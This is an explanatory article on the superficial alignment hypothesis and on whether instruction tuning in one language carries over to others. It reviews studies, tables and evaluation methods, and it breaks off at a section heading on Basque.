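# The superficial alignment hypothesis tested across languages

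## What does the superficial alignment hypothesis predict when the language changes?

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. A language model first goes through a long stage of learning from raw text, then a short stage of learning to answer people. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, nearly everything the chatbot knows and can do comes from the long stage, and the short stage mostly determines the style of its answers. The idea dates from 2023 and rests on experiments in English. Most language models also learn from text in other languages, so a fairly simple way to test the hypothesis is to tune a model in one language and observe how it behaves in another.

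### Pretraining, tuning and uneven languages

During pretraining, the long stage, the model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it, but it may just as well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

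Instruction tuning changes this. Developers collect pairs of an instruction $x$ and a good response $y$ and train the base model further on them. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative log-probability of the response given the instruction. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write it as

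$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and the average runs over the example pairs. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token, $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Nothing in that sum separates style from substance. A token that opens a reply politely and a token that gives the right date enter it on equal terms, so nobody can read the hypothesis off the training method. It needs experiments.

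Full tuning updates every weight, while low-rank adaptation, proposed in the paper *LoRA*, freezes the pretrained weights and trains two small matrices beside each large one. For a weight matrix of $m$ by $n$, full tuning adjusts $mn$ numbers and LoRA at rank $r$ adjusts $mr + rn$ (*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, 2024). With $m = n = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA also shifts token probabilities less than full tuning does and keeps the model closer to its pretrained knowledge, so a result from one method may not hold for the other. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites work by Biderman and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. In that work, LoRA at rank 256 matched full tuning when trained on instructions but did worse in continued pretraining,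 which is more next-word training on raw text. This fits the hypothesis rather well, since learning to follow instructions apparently takes a smaller change to the weights than learning from new text.

The amount of pretraining text varies widely between languages. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) was trained on two trillion tokens, and nearly 90% of its data was English, as Slator's *English at META* reports from Meta's own paper. German made up 0.17%, French 0.16% and Chinese 0.13%, according to MultiLingual's *Meta researchers share Llama 2, a safer, open-source large language model*. A model with such a mix is English-centric. A tiny share can still amount to a lot of text, since 0.17% of two trillion tokens is 3.4 billion, more German than anyone reads in a lifetime. Other developers use different mixes, such as Teuken-7B's, which is about 40% English and about 50% other European text, according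 to Universität Bonn. Researchers call a language high-, medium- or low-resource depending on whether a model's pretraining data contains much, some or very little text in it.

### The hypothesis and its first test

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA* and gave it its usual form. They propose that a model gains what it knows and can do "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it which of the formats it has already learned to use when answering people. By alignment they mean instruction tuning together with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A base model can continue the same prompt in many formats, such as a forum quarrel, a quiz, an encyclopaedia entry or a helpful reply, and tuning narrows these to the helpful reply. They infer that, if the hypothesis is right,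 "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

The researchers tested the hypothesis with 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses kept to one style. The researchers tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion weights, on this set to produce LIMA. They then asked crowd workers to compare LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems available in April 2023. The workers rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58% and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better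 than the same base model tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. When the researchers read 50 of LIMA's answers closely, they found that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent.

Two side experiments bear more directly on the hypothesis. In the first, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on filtered Stack Exchange answers. They enlarged the training set up to sixteenfold, but the helpfulness scores assigned by ChatGPT stayed flat. In the second, they added 30 multi-turn dialogues to the thousand single exchanges. The share of excellent replies in live conversation rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so the base model probably had most of the ability already.

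All of these evaluations measure which answers people (or ChatGPT) like. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* objects to the lack of benchmark tests, calls the wording "a bit vague" and points out that Zhou and colleagues never define how much tuning is sufficient. It therefore argues against the corollary, as the more concrete part. The complaint is fair, and much of the later dispute depends on what counts as "sufficient".

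### Three predictions

Suppose developers pretrain a model on English and German text, then tune it only on English instruction-response pairs. Tuning gives the model no direct signal about how to answer a German user. The hypothesis predicts that it should still answer well, because it already learned German in pretraining and the English examples selected a helpful style of reply, which is hardly specific to English. The **transfer prediction** is that instruction following learned in one language should appear in the other languages of pretraining. Researchers call performance in a language absent from the tuning data zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, and they call the language being tested the target language.

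The derivation also assumes that the format of a helpful reply is the same across languages. If a base model had learned a separate format for each language, English tuning could leave the German one unchanged and still be entirely superficial. Under this assumption, it would be evidence against the hypothesis if a model with plenty of German in its pretraining followed English instructions after tuning but continued German ones as ordinary text. The same failure in a language with almost no pretraining text would not be evidence against it, because the model would have little ability in that language for tuning to bring out.

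The **small-data prediction** is that, as in the LIMA corollary, about a thousand good examples should be enough to bring out the behaviour in each language. If quality rose steadily from 1,000 to 10,000 to 50,000 examples, that would count against the prediction, provided the examples stayed equally good and equally varied. That condition is hard to meet. In *M-DaQ*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used their own selection method to pick sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and compared them with an unfiltered set of 52,000 in eight languages. The larger sets did worse, which they take as support for the hypothesis. But a method that picks the best-scoring examples first will fill a larger set with poorer ones, so the comparison mixes quantity with quality. The figure of a thousand is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found their 7-billion-weight model more stable with at least 2,000 examples,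 and *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) reports that, at that model size, LIMA-style data in several languages did worse than an equal amount of synthetic data.

Most non-English tuning data is machine-translated and reads like it. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes that this should matter little if the model learns only a response template from its examples.

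The third expectation, the **pretraining-limit prediction**, follows from the first half of the hypothesis. If knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, then no tuning data should raise a model's knowledge, reasoning or fluency in a language above the limits that pretraining set. A base model with weak Swahili should still have weak Swahili after tuning on 50,000 Swahili examples. Evidence against the prediction would be a gain in fluency or accuracy beyond anything the base model could produce with a well-chosen prompt or after many attempts. Comparing the tuned model with a single naive attempt by the base model is not enough, since base models often fail at tasks only because they do not treat the prompt as a task.

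In low-resource languages, the last two predictions interact. Suppose tuning on a thousand examples yields clumsy answers. If fifty thousand examples yield equally clumsy ones, the limit holds, and the thousand had already brought out whatever the model knew. If fifty thousand yield good answers, tuning has taught the model some of the language, and the hypothesis fails in that case. Zhao and colleagues make the condition explicit in their restatement, which says that tuning supplies only intention and style, assuming the model acquired sufficient knowledge beforehand.

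### Where knowledge comes from and how the model stores it

The superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues says that tuning adds no knowledge, or almost none. It is about when a model acquires a fact, and it is compatible with any arrangement of facts inside the weights. When several languages are involved, the hypothesis tends to be confused with a second claim, which Zhou and colleagues do not make. This second claim is that a model stores its pretrained knowledge separately for each language, so that it can use a fact from French text only when asked in French.

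*Lens* (2024) applies the hypothesis to multiple languages, proposing that they already share most knowledge after pretraining and that tuning heavily on English confines the other languages to English-specific formats. Someone else could accept the hypothesis but believe that each language has its own store of knowledge. On both views, tuning adds almost no knowledge.

Suppose a fact about a small French town appears in pretraining only in French documents. Developers then tune the model in English, and it answers a question about the fact correctly in French but wrongly in English. The fact came from pretraining, and tuning neither added nor removed it, so the result is consistent with the hypothesis's claim about which stage supplies knowledge. The failure shows that the model is poor at retrieving a fact learned in French when the question is in English, which is evidence about how it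 stores facts, or at least how it accesses them. Contradicting the hypothesis would require a fact that the base model could not produce in any language, under any reasonable prompt, but that the model can produce after tuning.

The hypothesis predicts that pretraining as a whole limits what a model can do in any one language. If languages share knowledge, a model trained on little German text can still give informed answers in German by drawing on what it learned in English. But fluency depends on German word order and endings, which the model has to learn mostly from German text. The hypothesis therefore allows for a model that knows a great deal but expresses it badly in German.

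If tuning on a few hundred German examples that never mention the fact enabled the model to state it in German, the result would be open to two interpretations. The tuning would have made the fact accessible in German without supplying any knowledge, which defenders of the hypothesis could call learning a format and critics could call gaining a new ability.

### Challenges from work in English

The hypothesis was already disputed before anyone tested it in other languages. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, split it into three claims: that a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining, that tuning is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities, and that a small number of examples saturates performance on a task. They tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples and scored them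 on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. In mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, following a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$.

In their most telling comparison, Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on two datasets of a thousand examples each. The model tuned on the LIMA examples solved 14.7% of GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, while the model tuned on maths examples solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the maths model's in 0.24%. Preference scores of the kind LIMA relied on can therefore favour the less accurate model. The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors were largely gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling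 with more examples.

To test new knowledge, they assembled 100 news events from after the model's pretraining data ended, each with a direct question and a question needing one further step. Tuning on the events raised the base model's score from 8% to 65% on the direct questions and from 12% to 37% on the harder ones. A model first tuned for multi-step reasoning reached 81% and 55%. The direct questions were also the training prompts, so those scores partly reflect recall, and the harder questions are better evidence. Tuning can evidently add facts to a model, so knowledge does not come *entirely* from pretraining. But Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and they were describing ordinary instruction tuning, which seldom includes recent news. The reasoning results are a more serious problem for their hypothesis than these.

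A year later, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze all the inner layers of the base Llama 2 model and trained only an adjustment to the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. The goal was to match the token probabilities of Llama 2's chat version. They reason that whatever this adjustment recovers is restyling, because the model still processes the context as it did after pretraining.

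The adjustment recovered all of the chat model's improvement on tests of toxic and harmful output, and on average 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers, and 58% of the gain on GSM8k. On one problem, it reproduced the chat model's step-by-step layout but not its correct addition. Asked for the total price of three orders of pastries, the plain base model added up the prices per dozen and got $203. With the new last layer, it worked in steps and found the three subtotals correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. The base and chat models also diverged most in the first ten or so tokens of a reply. This agrees with other work on English, cited in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which finds that tuning mostly changes early and stylistic tokens.

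Two measures of superficiality give conflicting results in this experiment. Harmlessness was wholly superficial by the last-layer test. Yet tuning the same base models on the LIMA data, which contains only 13 examples of refusal, raised the share of harmful answers to harmful questions from 66% to 84% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to 82% in the 13-billion-parameter model. A behaviour can be superficial by the last-layer test and still require more examples, or different ones, than a general set of a thousand provides.

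Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute such clashes to the original hypothesis's loosely defined terms. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of performance using that model. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many otherwise complex tasks need only short programs when those programs can use a pretrained model. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8k; none of the three base models in the study had started above 29.6%. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

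Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that one must always state the level of performance, because a little information can be enough for a good score while saturating the task may take far more. They reply to Chen and colleagues that changing only the last layer is a poor way to adapt a model, since it gives neither short programs nor high accuracy, and that superficial need not mean linear. Both replies are reasonable, but they save the hypothesis partly by weakening it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to specify how short a program must be, and the lengths they report are upper bounds because nobody can compute the true minimum. For reinforcement learning, researchers still disagree over whether training adds abilities or makes rare behaviours common, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes.

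### Format or ability

All of these disputes depend on distinguishing format from ability, which is hard to do. Writing out a sum in steps looks like format, and counts as format under the last-layer test, but it helped raise the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 3.7% to 14.0% on maths problems. When several languages are involved, even the choice of language for the reply is hard to classify as format or ability.

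Suppose a model tuned on English instruction-response pairs answers a German question correctly, but in English. This lowers its reply-language agreement, the share of replies written in the language of the user's prompt. The cause could be format. The training data fit the rule "reply in English" exactly as well as the rule "reply in the user's language", so the model may have learned the wrong rule even though it can still write good German. The cause could equally be ability. If the model understands German but writes it badly, English is the more probable continuation. Both causes produce the same score, but supplying the first few German words of the answer would help to distinguish them. A model that writes German well would continue fluently, while one that writes it poorly would make mistakes or switch back to English.

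Li and Liu offer a more general criterion based on a model's accessible support, the behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget of sampling and search. Training elicits a capability if it makes these behaviours more frequent, and creates one if it brings new behaviours within reach. To apply this test, the experimenter would sample the base model's replies to German questions many times and count the good German ones. If one in ten were good, the later gain would be a clear case of eliciting. But a language model gives almost any string of tokens some probability above zero, so the conclusion can depend on the budget. If one reply in ten thousand is good German, an experimenter who draws a hundred samples will probably conclude that tuning created the ability, while one who draws a million will conclude that it was already there. Li and Liu present accessible support as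 a diagnostic idea with no unique way to estimate it.

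## Does instruction following learned in one language carry over to others?

Instruction following mostly carries over to other languages if the model learned the target language reasonably well in pretraining. The most direct evidence comes from two 2024 experiments, one using a model pretrained on hundreds of languages and the other using English-centric models. The researchers measured success too differently for the results to be compared on a single scale.

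### Twelve languages, one base model

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, used PaLM 2-S, one of a family of models that Google had pretrained on hundreds of languages. They combined the 1,000 LIMA examples with 3,640 prompts and replies from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations, and used Google Translate to produce the same 4,640-example tuning set in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. They tuned a separate copy of the base model on each version and tested every copy on 617 further instructions in all twelve languages. Because the sets contain the same examples, a difference between the Finnish-tuned and Arabic-tuned models cannot come from the number or content of the examples, though it can come from a bad translation.

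As a yardstick for each target language, the researchers used the model tuned in that language. To score the Italian-tuned model in Finnish, for instance, they set its answers to the Finnish prompts beside those of the Finnish-tuned model. The larger PaLM 2-L, already tuned to follow instructions, served as the LLM judge, that is, a language model that compares the answers of other models. It judged every pair twice, with the order of the two answers reversed. An answer won if the judge picked it both times. If the judge's choice changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, so that with $W$ wins and $T$ ties over $N$ prompts

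$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{W + 0.5\,T}{N}$$

Suppose the Italian-tuned model wins 150 of the 617 Finnish comparisons, ties 200 and loses 267. Its score is $100 \times (150 + 100)/617$, or about 40.5. A score of 50 means that a model did as well as the one tuned in the target language. A score of 30 could mean that a model won 30% of the comparisons and lost the rest, or that it never won but tied 60%. If tuning taught only a format that all languages share, every model should score about 50 in every language.

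All twelve source languages produced some transfer. Hindi was the weakest source, but the Hindi-tuned model still scored above 30 in nine of the other eleven languages. English had the highest average, and Italian and Spanish were also consistently high. English had an advantage, though, because its examples were the only ones that had not been machine-translated.

A score of 30 might be no better than an untuned model's, so Shaham and colleagues also compared the tuned models with the base model. They found that tuning in any one of the languages greatly improved the answers in all of them. Much of the improvement therefore transfers between languages, as the transfer prediction requires. But 30 is well below 50, so some of the improvement evidently does not transfer.

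### Forty examples in other languages

A few non-English examples recovered much of the instruction-following ability that had not carried over from English. Shaham and colleagues kept the size of the tuning set fixed and replaced some of the English examples with translations, so that each example appeared once, in a single language. Replacing 1% of the set added about 40 non-English examples, or three or four for each of the eleven languages, and scores in those languages rose markedly. When they divided the whole set evenly among all twelve languages, each language had fewer than 400 examples. In eight of the twelve, the resulting model still did as well as or better than a model tuned on all 4,640 examples in that language.

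More surprisingly, the gains extended to languages absent from the tuning data. The researchers repeated the experiment with English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili as tuning languages and tested the model on the other six. Mixing in 1% multilingual examples was again enough to raise the scores in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese. They then varied the number of tuning languages from one to six while keeping the total number of examples constant. The average score in the untuned languages rose with each added language up to the fourth, reaching almost 50, and then levelled off. To check that this did not depend on the choice of languages, they also divided all twelve into random pairs and tuned a model on each pair, with half the examples in each language. These models transferred better to the remaining ten languages than models tuned on either language alone.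 Kew and colleagues, working at the same time, found that a few tuning languages also improve transfer in English-centric models.

Forty translated examples, none of them in Hebrew or Estonian, cannot teach a model either language. The base model must already have had whatever ability the examples brought out, so the result favours the hypothesis. Thirty dialogues similarly made LIMA competent at conversation. Shaham and colleagues read 240 replies from models tuned in a language other than that of the prompt, and 239 were already in the prompt's language, so learning to reply in the user's language does not explain the improvement. The extra languages must have improved something else about the answers, but the score only counts which answer the judge preferred, so it cannot show what.

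Related languages did not consistently help each other. In a separate test on seven Slavic languages, models tuned on Croatian or Czech did better in Russian than a model tuned on Serbian, even though Serbian and Russian were the only languages in the test written in Cyrillic. Slovak was a comparatively poor source for Czech, although speakers of the two languages can largely understand each other. The amount of pretraining text in the source language also hardly mattered. Its correlation with average transfer was 0.22, which is negligible for a sample of eleven languages. These results agree with the idea that tuning examples mainly convey a format, because a format does not depend on a particular language.

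### Parity with what?

All these scores compare two models with the same pretraining. If PaLM 2-S writes poor Swahili, the English-tuned and Swahili-tuned models will write equally poor Swahili, and the score will be 50. The score would also be 50 if both wrote equally excellent Swahili. The scores therefore don't measure the absolute quality of the answers. They also don't test the pretraining-limit prediction, because any limit from pretraining affects both models equally. Scores for different target languages aren't comparable either, because the comparison model is different for each language.

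Shaham and colleagues had two native speakers each of English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew grade 50 answers from the model tuned in their language as excellent, pass or fail. The grades were similar to or better than those Zhou and colleagues had reported for LIMA in English. So in these four languages, a model that matches the one tuned in that language matches a decent assistant. Shaham and colleagues did not run this check for Swahili, Estonian or Hindi, which are among the languages where it would be most useful.

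The judge was fairly reliable in the same four languages. It agreed with human choices 79.5% of the time in English, 77% in Spanish, 76.5% in Russian and 75% in Hebrew, while two humans agreed with each other 79% to 85% of the time. For non-English languages, the opponent had also learned from machine-translated text, which perhaps made it easier to match than a model tuned on replies originally written in the language.

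### Rating the answers one by one

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, graded each answer separately instead of comparing it with another model's answer, whose quality could vary by language. Their main model was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, an English-centric base model with very little French in its pretraining data, according to Meta's figures. They tuned it on Dolly, a set of 15,000 English instructions and responses that Databricks crowdsourced, and then prompted it in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. Native or fluent speakers at their laboratory rated the answers to 30 prompts per language from 0 to 2 on six criteria: helpfulness, correct language, fluency, factual accuracy, logical coherence and harmlessness. GPT-3.5 rated the answers to a larger set of 113 prompts on the same criteria.

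The main model, which was English-centric and tuned only on English, learned to answer in French, Portuguese and Russian, usually in the right language and in readable prose. Its answers were less helpful than in English, partly because it got more facts wrong. Human raters gave it 1.77 for helpfulness in English and 1.35 on average in the other three languages. Factual accuracy fell from 1.80 to 1.46, fluency from 2.00 to 1.81, and correct language from 2.00 to 1.87, while harmlessness hardly changed. The model explained the rules of American sports well in English but often invented them in the other languages. It also made more calculation errors and sometimes gave advice too obvious to be useful, such as telling a Russian user to install a window blind by following the instructions that came with it.

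This pattern fits the hypothesis fairly well. The form of a helpful reply carried over to other languages with small losses. Factual accuracy suffered most, but the English scores show that the model could produce many of the facts in English. This suggests difficulty retrieving facts across languages more than a failure of tuning. Fluency also varied by language, scoring 1.93 in Portuguese and 1.90 in French but only 1.59 in Russian, where the model occasionally made up words.

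Chirkova and Nikoulina excluded replies in the wrong language when scoring the five criteria other than language, so that a good English answer to a French question would not lower the fluency score. The helpfulness score of 1.35 therefore covers only replies in the right language. A French user who sometimes gets English replies would probably rate the model lower.

To see which parts of the main configuration mattered, the researchers changed it piece by piece. They also used Tower, a version of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 with continued pretraining on ten languages, and a version of Dolly that they had machine-translated into French, Portuguese and Russian. The table gives the human ratings, averaged over the three non-English languages except in the first column of numbers.

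| Base model and tuning | Helpfulness in English | Helpfulness | Correct language | Fluency | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, English Dolly | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly in four languages | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.24 |
| Llama 2 13B, English Dolly, LoRA | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| Llama 2 13B, English LIMA | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
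| Llama 2 7B, English Dolly | 1.87 | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| Tower 7B, English Dolly | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.31 |
| Tower 7B, Dolly in four languages | 1.57 | 1.20 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 1.26 |

Multilingual pretraining brought small gains in form but did not improve factual accuracy. Tower scored 1.89 for correct language and 1.94 for fluency, against 1.71 and 1.88 for the Llama 2 model of the same size. Translated tuning data raised only the score for correct language, from 1.87 to 1.96 in the 13-billion-weight model, while helpfulness fell from 1.35 to 1.09. Fluency did not change after tuning on ten thousand or more French examples, though it should have risen if tuning data could teach a model to write better French. This result matches the pretraining-limit prediction, but the examples were machine translations, so their French may have been too poor to teach fluency.

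With only 30 prompts, small differences in the table mean little. In English, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 1.87 for helpfulness and the larger Llama 2 scored 1.77, a gap that three answers rated one grade higher would produce. The drop with LIMA is far too large to come from a few ratings. The drop in helpfulness with translated Dolly is probably real too, since the ratings GPT-3.5 gave on the larger set also fell, from 1.72 to 1.57.

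### Layout instructions and replies in another language

Chirkova and Nikoulina also added extra requirements to the prompts in English and Russian. The model met 62% of them in English and 65% in Russian. It followed requests for a scientific style 92% of the time in both languages, and was slightly better at keeping answers short in Russian than in English.

The model rarely followed several layout instructions in either language. It began each point with an arrow, as asked, in 7% of cases in English and 14% in Russian, and capitalised first letters as instructed in 7% of cases in both. These results don't show a failure of transfer, because English tuning had not produced the behaviour in English either. However, the model formatted its answer as an HTML page in 57% of English cases and only 14% of Russian ones, which is some evidence against the view that formats carry over freely. But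 some of these instructions were tested on little more than a dozen prompts, and a web page may also be harder to write in Russian than in English.

The strangest result is that the model followed requests to answer in a third language, such as a Russian request for a German reply, 79% of the time when the request was in Russian but 47% of the time when it was in English. The English examples may have taught the model to answer English prompts in English, a habit it had no chance to learn for Russian.

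### The learning rate and the size of the tuning set

Transfer in these experiments depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Chirkova and Nikoulina trained every configuration at three rates and automatically checked the replies for language, spelling and relevance. For full tuning, the middle rate of $10^{-5}$ worked well in all four languages on everything except LIMA. At $10^{-6}$ the model learned too little, and some of its replies were irrelevant to the task. At $10^{-4}$ it overfitted to the language of the tuning data and began to answer in the wrong language or mix languages within a reply. LoRA needed a rate of $10^{-4}$ to do well, and even then it lost more performance in other languages than in English.

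Earlier work had reported that English-centric models often reply in the wrong language after being tuned on English. Chirkova and Nikoulina found that this rarely happened once they chose the learning rate with other languages in mind. A negative result on transfer can therefore come from overly aggressive training rather than a gap in the base model. Developers who check only English answers when choosing settings could easily miss the damage. The result also slightly weakens the claim that transfer needs no target-language material, because the researchers used prompts in French, Portuguese and Russian to choose the rate, even though they never trained the model on them.

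No learning rate made the model tuned on LIMA work well outside English. Its helpfulness there fell to 0.94 and its score for correct language to 1.27, and in Russian the raters gave it 0.68 for helpfulness and 0.84 for fluency. These scores exclude replies in English, so the model was often incoherent even when it answered in the right language. In English, it scored 1.60 for helpfulness and the maximum 2.00 for correct language, so a developer who tested it only in English would have noticed few problems.

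The researchers suspected that the size of the set, not its contents, explained the result, so they tested a smaller version of Dolly, which gave similar results. After training on a thousand English examples, Llama 2 was a tolerable assistant in English but not in other languages, contrary to what the small-data and transfer predictions together suggest. One possible reason is that training lasted equally long for every set, so the model went over each example in a small set more often. Another is that Llama 2 was pretrained on little text in the target languages.

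Outside English, GPT-3.5 scored the LIMA model about as low as the human raters did for correct language (1.34), fluency (1.29) and logical coherence (1.45). But it gave 1.52 for helpfulness, while the human raters gave 0.94. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute this difference to length, because the LIMA model wrote much longer answers and GPT-3.5 tends to favour long ones. This is a reason for some caution about any transfer result that rests only on an LLM judge's helpfulness scores.

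### Where the two studies disagree

Shaham and colleagues' models nearly always replied in the right language, which they attributed to PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining. Chirkova and Nikoulina object that English-centric Llama 2 models do nearly as well, given enough tuning data and a suitable learning rate. Both can be right, because multilingual pretraining seems to make transfer reliable even with a small tuning set, while a base model with little multilingual pretraining transfers only if the developer tunes it with some care. Both experiments used the LIMA examples, one as part of a set of 4,640 and the other alone. Because neither study varied both the base model and the number of examples, the difference in outcome may come from either or both.

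The two studies also got different results from translated tuning data. It raised PaLM 2's side-by-side scores, whereas in Llama 2 it improved only the language of the reply and lowered helpfulness. One study used 40 translated examples and the other used three complete translations of Dolly, and their translation systems differed greatly too. They also used different measures. An LLM judge's preference between two answers does not establish whether either is true, and Chirkova and Nikoulina found the greatest losses in factual accuracy.

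The human ratings cover only French, Portuguese and Russian, which are all high-resource languages as usually measured by the amount of text on the web, so they are not evidence about Swahili. The side-by-side scores include Swahili but measure only relative quality. Both sets of base models date from 2023, so they are old by 2026 standards.

### Tests on newer models

In the closest replication, *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) tuned Cohere's multilingual Aya 23 models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They began with 10,000 English examples and added equal numbers in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, up to 5,000 of each. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 200 prompts per language on a scale of 1 to 5, with a penalty for replies in the wrong language.

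In the 7-billion-weight model, instruction following outside English improved up to about 400 examples per language, then levelled off. In the 35-billion-weight model, tuning on English alone worked nearly as well as multilingual tuning. Llama 3.1 gained more from the additional languages than Aya did, and Shimabucoro and colleagues suspect this is because Llama's pretraining contained less text in those languages. They chose their learning rate through a search, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

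The researchers also tested Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which were never in the tuning data. These languages generally improved when the tuned languages did, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for the smaller Aya model and 0.83 for Llama 3.1. But in the smaller models they trailed the tuned languages by a roughly constant margin, however much data in other languages the researchers added. This result is less favourable to the transfer prediction than the near-parity that Shaham and colleagues reported for PaLM 2. At 35 billion weights the margin was minimal, and it slightly favoured the untuned languages when the researchers mixed instruction following with other tasks.

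A much larger tuning experiment suggests that size is not the whole explanation. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) tuned nine base models on about half a million examples in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and separately on the English originals of the source datasets. Three models come from the English-centric OLMo 2 family, three from EuroLLM, which concentrates on European languages, and three from the broadly multilingual Qwen3. The table shows their scores on a five-language benchmark that checks whether answers obey explicit constraints.

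| Base model | English tuning | Five-language tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 21.1 | 32.9 | 11.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 34.0 | 47.8 | 13.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 42.6 | 52.1 | 9.5 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 27.1 | 31.7 | 4.6 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 41.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 46.4 | 49.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.1 | 52.9 | 1.8 |

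Tuning in English alone worked almost as well as tuning in all five languages for Qwen3, but fell well short for OLMo 2 at every size. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model tuned in English scored barely higher than a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Pretraining in the target languages seems to matter more for transfer than parameter count, although the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM model, with its gap of 8.5, does not fit this pattern neatly.

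The language of the examples probably accounts for most of the 13.8-point gain by the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. Better responses might explain part of it, because Baiamonte and colleagues had openly licensed models write new responses for much of the multilingual set. But better responses should also have helped in English, and on an English test of the same kind the model scored 56.0 after multilingual tuning and 61.6 after English tuning. The choice of tuning set had much less effect on knowledge, changing the OLMo 2 scores by at most 3 points on a multiple-choice test in the four non-English languages.

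Other results also indicate that tuning on more than one language helps, even where English tuning already works. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that adding a single language to English tuning data beat English alone in 74% of the configurations tried on Qwen-3 and Gemma-3. In *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning*, a 7-billion-parameter model whose pretraining text was about 42% English did better in German, Italian and Spanish when tuned on five languages than when tuned only on the language being tested. However, the five-language set was five times as large, and its size may have contributed to the improvement.

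### Basque: English instructions and Basque text

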